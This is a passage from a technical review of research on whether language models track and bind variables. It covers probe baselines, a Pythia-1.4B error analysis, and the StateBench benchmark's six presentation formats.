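One of the paper's Python tests gives a more positive result. Six models had to track a variable whose final value was not written in the program. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the $1/K$ baseline. This suggests that the activations hold more than the numbers in the prompt, although the baseline is hard to interpret because it is based on those numbers, which don't include the right value.

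The result also doesn't show that the model had the answer and failed to pass it on to its output. The right value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of these cases, and the probe never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain the problem with an artificial model that has two answers, 0 and 1:

| True answer | Model's score for 0 | Model's score for 1 | Model's answer |
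|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This model always answers 0, but the correct answer can always be determined from its score for 1. A probe that finds the correct answer in the model's activations therefore finds information that the output scores already contain.

They tested this on 193 errors from the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, using lists of names and tasks. A probe on the final activation found the right answer in 14% of cases, and a probe on the model's output scores found it in 18%. There was no sign that the activation contained more information than the scores, though the training sets were small. In *Legible Failures*, an earlier paper by the same researchers and a colleague, probes on wrong answers beat the present-set baseline by 19.6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence of information about the pairs, but it can't show where the model's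 own process goes wrong.

According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), models learn to track variables more easily when print statements reveal their values. Ordinary code rarely reveals values this way, and a line may run only if some unknown condition holds. If a variable could therefore be either 3 or 7, a model should represent both possibilities, but a probe for a single value would make this look like a failure to track the variable.

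### The same updates in six formats

Tests of models' answers avoid the problems with probes, and they also show how much depends on how the text presents a variable. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which gives models a sequence of updates and asks for the final value of every variable. It has four levels of difficulty:

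| Level | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Values never change | x = 4 | Find the assignment |
| New values replace old ones | x = 4, later x = 2 | Find the latest assignment |
| Updates use the old value | x = x + 5 | Calculate each new value |
| Variables exchange values | Swap x and y | Follow each value from one name to another |

In the two easier levels, a model can succeed by finding the right number in the text. The two harder levels use swaps and updates. Swaps test binding, since every answer is in the text and only the pairing of variables and values changes. Updates such as "x = x + 5" also require calculation.

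The benchmark presents the same sequences in six formats. Each row below gives a variable a new value and then copies that value to another variable:

| Format | New value | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Integer code | a <- 38 | TMP <- a |
| Spreadsheet | Enter 38 in cell A1 | Copy cell A1 into the scratch cell |
| Painted cubes | Paint cube 1 ivory | Paint the mixing cube the same colour as cube 1 |
| People in rooms | Alice enters the canteen | Taylor moves to Alice's location |
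| Status lights | Set light A to ivory | Set the buffer light to the colour of light A |
| Magic numbers | The number for "hollow" is 9580157 | The number for "temporary" becomes the number for "hollow" |

The last format imitates RULER, an established test of how well models use long texts, and hides the updates among unrelated sentences. The models found it much easier than the spreadsheet format. On sequences where values never change, small models had almost perfect accuracy in the RULER format but were close to chance (20%, with five possible answers) in the spreadsheet format. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled long sequences better in the RULER format.

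A system that applied the same rules to variables in any wording would do equally well in all six formats. These models clearly don't, but the comparison can't show why, because the formats also differ in their names, values, sentence lengths and filler text. The models may have seen more text like RULER in training, and labels such as A1, B1 and C1 may be easier to confuse than "hollow" and "silver".

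Format doesn't explain all the failures, because the benchmark's main results for these models use each model's best score in any format. The 7-billion-parameter models still scored only about 90% when new values replaced old ones, and every model was at chance when variables exchanged values. The researchers also tested four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final values. These did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy collapsed when the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The failures on long texts show that these models don't always update bindings reliably, though they may still be able to bind variables in a short program.

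### Earlier claims that rest on probes

The present-set baseline also changes how to interpret earlier probe results. In "Let a = 7 and b = 3", the baseline for the value of a is 50%, so a probe with 40% accuracy would not be evidence of binding, even though random guessing among ten digits would be only 10% accurate.

Karim and colleagues compared their probe's 74% accuracy on the model's wrong answers with a chance level of about 2%. But each prompt assigned only two words, which puts the present-set baseline at 50%. The baseline could be higher still, because a wrong answer can itself be a clue. If the model always names one of the $K$ words in the prompt, a probe that avoids the model's wrong answer has a

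$$\frac{1}{K-1}$$

chance of being right, and with two words it would always be right. How much this matters depends on how often the model's errors named the other word. The 74% is therefore much weaker evidence that the model had bound the right word to the key than the comparison with 2% suggests.

Other probe results are more convincing. Zhang and McCoy's probes almost always identified the subject of a sentence correctly in Qwen3-8B, with accuracy far above the present-set baseline. Naganna and colleagues' probes for the results of calculations are less able to rely on visible answers, but a probe could do part of the arithmetic itself. Cheng and colleagues' patching experiments are better evidence of where the calculation starts.
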